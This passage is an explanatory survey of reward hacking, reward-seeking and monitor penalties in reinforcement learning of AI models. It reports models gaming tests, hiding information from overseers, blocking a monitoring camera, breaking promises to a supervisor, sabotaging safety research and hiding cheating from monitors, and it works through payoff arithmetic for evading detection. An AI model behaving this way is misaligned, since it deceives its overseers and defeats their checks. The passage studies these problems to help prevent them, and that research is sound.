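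In a simulated 3D world where feedback passed through objects that the agent could disturb, standard agents learned to tamper with the feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

The guarantee fails if the corruption depends on which action is being rated. An agent that rewrote the grader to give 10 to tampering and 0 to everything else would still be rewarded for tampering. The supervisor also has to judge actions that never happen, so it has no outcome to look at. That may be manageable for a single file edit but is much harder for a long piece of research.

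### MONA

Some tampering takes several steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the reward that follows, so an early step that makes a later exploit possible gets some of the credit for it. MONA credits a step only with its own immediate reward and with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step looks for the future:

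MONA credit = r_t + approval of step t

This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 between steps. The overseer has to supply the foresight that the algorithm gives up.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. The figures here are invented, and both methods receive the approval:

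| First step | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Trivial tests | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to write trivial tests because they are easy to pass. MONA does not use the later reward to train the step that wrote the tests. In the experiment, ordinary training produced weaker tests and worse programs while the measured reward went up, and MONA avoided this.

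The other two experiments had similar results. In one, a language model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them, with a reward that was biased by nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues about the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the other, a simple agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes than it should. Agents trained with MONA learned neither trick, and preventing the tricks did not require the overseer to recognise them.

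MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits within a single step, so its protection depends on where designers draw the line between steps. If one step includes a whole coding session, the agent can write a weak test and exploit it before the step ends. The overseer must also judge each step by its expected results, before seeing the actual ones. An overseer who waits for the outcome and approves the steps that led to high reward restores the incentive that MONA removes.

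With MONA, the policy can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer fails to see the value of its early steps. Finding such strategies is a main reason to use reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues wanted to leave credit assignment to the algorithm, but under MONA the overseer does part of it. The experiments used two-step tasks and a small grid, so they don't show how much ability a large agent would lose on work that takes hundreds of steps.

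## Why a reward does not settle what the model learns

A grader scores only the outputs the policy produces during training, even if every score is correct and the policy cannot alter the grader. Many rules can produce those outputs and earn the same reward, yet lead to different behaviour outside training. The learning algorithm, the training data and the starting model determine which rule the policy learns.

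### One reward, several rules

In an early demonstration in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

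The reward function was not at fault here. "Run right" and "find the coin" both earned full reward in every training level, so no algorithm could have told them apart by their scores. If the designers had moved the coin in one level out of ten to a place where an agent running right would miss it, "run right" would have averaged 0.9 and "find the coin" 1. But the designers would have needed to know in advance that the coin's position mattered.

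Similarly, rewarding correct answers does not determine how a language model reasons. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that training Qwen2.5 models on reasoning tasks with such rewards raised their accuracy. But the training did not reliably make their written reasoning influence their answers more, or make it complete enough for a verifier to reach the answer from the reasoning alone. A little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could improve both, without any change to the reward.

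*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains such results by how strongly training reinforces the behaviour that a pattern of thinking leads to and how likely that pattern was at the start. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty combines the same two factors, so equally rewarded patterns keep the same odds relative to each other as they had at the start.

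Suppose one pattern starts out 99 times as likely as another, but the rarer one earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.05, the common pattern is still 13 times as likely after training. With β = 0.02, the rarer one becomes 1.5 times as likely as the common one. The reward function is the same in both cases, so which pattern ends up more likely depends on β, a setting of the learning algorithm. Random rewards were an extreme case, since the gains they produced in Qwen models could not have come from any information in the reward.

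The formula assumes a perfect optimiser, whereas a real policy can learn only from what it tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* stresses that exploration limits which behaviours the reward function evaluates. A pattern that appears in one rollout out of 10,000 has only a 0.6% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 64 rollouts. Chance also matters, and *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process in which the strategies a policy happens to explore first can determine the solution it learns.

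### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the company's models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors to a reward that it had applied in only one setting. The habit began with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

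The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and it led OpenAI to investigate the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

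OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they also became more common in responses without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 2 to 4 per hundred Nerdy responses, they would also roughly double in other responses, from a much lower starting rate. The same weights produce both kinds of response, and nothing in the update limits its effect to prompts with the Nerdy instructions.

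Creature words also spread through the training data. OpenAI reused some of the policy's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The reward had made creature words more common in those outputs, so imitating them made the next model more likely to use those words. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

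OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without one, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker. OpenAI does not report repeating the training run with only this reward removed, so it cannot say how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused outputs.

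Training a model on another model's outputs can pass on a habit without any reward. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) showed this with a small Qwen model that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Three other models trained to imitate its responses also began to rationalise. This could happen even when the examples contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so removing every response that broke a rule would not have prevented it.

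### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also learn more serious misbehavior. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in coding environments from the company's production training. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and try to sabotage AI safety research, though training had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

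The researchers then kept the reward the same but changed the instructions the model saw during training. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating against instructions makes it more likely to act like a character who ignores people's wishes. If the instructions permit the hack, it is no longer disobedient, so reinforcing it doesn't have this side effect.

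This technique is now called inoculation prompting. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which undesirable generalisation remained. The technique also leaves developers with a model that has learned to hack.

Experiments on open models have found some of the same spread. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the result depended on how a model had learned about the hacks. Describing the hacks in the prompt led to the most egregious examples of misbehaviour, while training on documents about them led to a higher overall rate of misbehaviour in some runs. The KL penalty made silent cheating more common in these experiments, but it also made the wider misbehaviour less common.

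### Do models come to seek reward itself?

One possible explanation for wider misbehaviour is that training produces models that try to get reward. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning high reward by unintended means, whatever the model's reasoning, while reward-seeking means working out what would earn high reward and acting on that. An agent in a boat-racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race was reward hacking, even though it had no concept of reward. A coding model that refrains from cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

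Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, optimise for reward, so it is a mistake to read a reward function as a description of an agent's goal. In the update formula, reward affects only how strongly training reinforces the actions the policy has just taken. If a robot earns reward for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations recognised the litter and moved the arm. The robot does not need to represent the reward or plan to get more of it.

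Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. But Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Thinking about the grader is also a computation, and training will reinforce it if it tends to come before high-scoring actions.

This is hard to test because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models had learned about the grader. They took checkpoints from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned each copy on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other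 copy's documents reversed these preferences.

The documents had to say that users and the grader had opposing preferences, because a helpful model told only about the grader's preference might have inferred that users wanted the same style. The documents also described only these preferences, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader's preferred style rose from early to late checkpoints. There was much less change when the documents gave two other parties conflicting preferences, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The researchers then ran a higher-stakes test in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could finish its task only by using it. In each version, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

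| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so that information changed little. Most of the effect came from the other version of the documents. After reading it, the model became honest, even though the documents said its developers' leaders preferred it to finish the task.

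The measurement gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. But the o3 results come from one training run, and the trend varied from test to test. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, and the experiment did not measure how that affects reward-seeking.

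In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji used the same method to try to reproduce the trend on Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. The effect did not appear. The project was one person's coursework on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that training with a verifier does not automatically make a model seek reward.

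Olmo's training was long enough to affect how the model thinks about tests. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs for a later version. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, those extra weeks roughly doubled how often the model wrote that someone might be evaluating it. The two findings are compatible because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever grades it.

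Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a possible reason why results differ between training runs. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

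A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts at odds of 1 to 100 relative to a strategy that earns no reward. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in every environment but starts at 1 to 10,000. Each round of training in an environment doubles the odds of any strategy that works there. After 20 rounds in one environment, the trick is still 100 times as likely as the general strategy. After one round in each of 20 environments, the odds of each environment's trick have doubled only once, to 2 to 100, while the odds of the general strategy have doubled 20 times, to about 105 to 1.

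*Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in a toy model, where enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even when it was very unlikely at the start. Both calculations assume that the general strategy works about as well as the special tricks, and that the policy tries it often enough for training to reinforce it. A large commercial training run probably contains far more kinds of environment than an academic one, which might explain the difference between o3 and Olmo, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

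Meinke, who worked on both the o3 experiments and the framework, wrote in December 2026 that models now converge on reward-seeking. His example is an AI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular attack, so he thinks the model arrived at it by pursuing a high score.

A strong habit of finishing tasks by any means could have produced the same attack. In a discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one participant doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thinks its aim in certain coding contexts is to solve the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The o3 experiments show that information about a grader can change behaviour,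 which one would not expect from Turner's argument alone. They do not show that reward is the model's only aim, or that it would pursue reward in every setting.

### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

If a policy learns whatever raises its expected reward, developers might simply make bad behaviour expensive. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays if:

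s_v · R − d · P > s_h · R

Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and loses 2 each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 90% of the time by breaking the rule and 30% by keeping it, and the monitor catches one violation in five. Breaking the rule then earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and keeping it earns 0.3. The penalty would have to exceed 3 for keeping the rule to earn more.

Baum argues that under these conditions training favours treating safety rules as obstacles, although they should be treated as evidence of what people want. A similar analysis applies to motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward whichever conclusion is rewarded, even if no grader reads the reasoning. Extra safety training may not help if the model can distinguish it from ordinary tasks, because the model can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

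Experiments in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) are consistent with the basic incentive. On a task that involved using computing resources, an agent completed more genuine work after training, but when its authorisation was restricted, it also broke the restrictions much more often than before. On a repair task, the agent's reported score approached the maximum while its repairs got worse. Training also led to some violations on tasks where the untrained model had committed none, although 48 attempts per setting could have missed rare violations.

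The inequality treats the detection rate d as fixed, but a policy can learn to avoid detection. If d falls from 20% to 10% during training, the penalty in the example has to exceed 6 instead of 3. False positives also raise the required penalty. If the monitor catches 20% of violations but also penalises 10% of honest attempts, the penalty again has to exceed 6. At that level honest attempts earn 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the agent would do better to attempt nothing.

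The inequality also assumes that the algorithm responds to average reward, so that a large enough penalty will work. *TAP* (2026) found that this can fail with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. In an invented group of eight rollouts, five act immediately, and one of those five causes harm. The other three first check whether the action is safe, which lowers their reward by 0.1.

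| Rollout | Advantage, penalty of 1 | Advantage, penalty of 8 | Advantage if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once and succeeds | +0.44 | +0.39 | +0.77 |
| Checks first | +0.29 | +0.36 | −1.29 |
| Acts at once and causes harm | −2.64 | −2.65 | – |

Making the penalty eight times as large hardly changes the update. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect, and the division turns the slightly lower reward for checking into a strong push against checking. One such group discourages checking about four times as strongly as a group with an accident encourages it. In the paper's experiments, even when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation and the agent rarely checked before acting.

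In the earlier example of open and silent cheating, hiding cost the agent nothing. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, adds the effort of concealment. If detected cheats always forfeit their reward, the two kinds of cheating earn:

open: v(1 − d_0) − k

hidden: v(1 − d_K) − c − k

Here v is the reward for cheating successfully, k is the effort of cheating, and c is the extra effort of hiding it. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_0 and hidden cheating with probability d_K. In this example, v = 1, k = 0.1, c = 0.1, d_0 = 0.9 and d_K = 0.3, and solving a task honestly yields 1 minus 0.4 for effort, or 0.6.

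| Behaviour | Detected cheats forfeit the reward | Cheating never earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a solvable task honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating openly | 0 | −0.1 |
| Cheating and hiding it | 0.5 | −0.2 |

With the penalty, the best choice is honest work on solvable tasks and hidden cheating on impossible ones. If cheating never earns reward, for instance because developers have repaired the tests, neither open nor hidden cheating has an advantage. Developers can repair the tests only if they know about the exploit.

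Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for reporting that it could not do the task. In the example, this reward has to exceed 0.5 to make such a report more rewarding than hidden cheating. Above 0.6, the agent would get more reward by declaring solvable tasks impossible, unless someone checked its reports. The workable range narrows as hidden cheating gets harder to detect.

Developers could also leave the reward alone and change how the learning algorithm handles detected reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT. When a monitor flags a hack, the algorithm restricts the resulting update to a small set of added parameters, which the developers delete after training. Flagged rollouts lose no reward, so training puts less pressure on the policy to hide its hacks. In experiments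 with small models and simple monitors, deleting those parameters prevented hacking, including some kinds that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.
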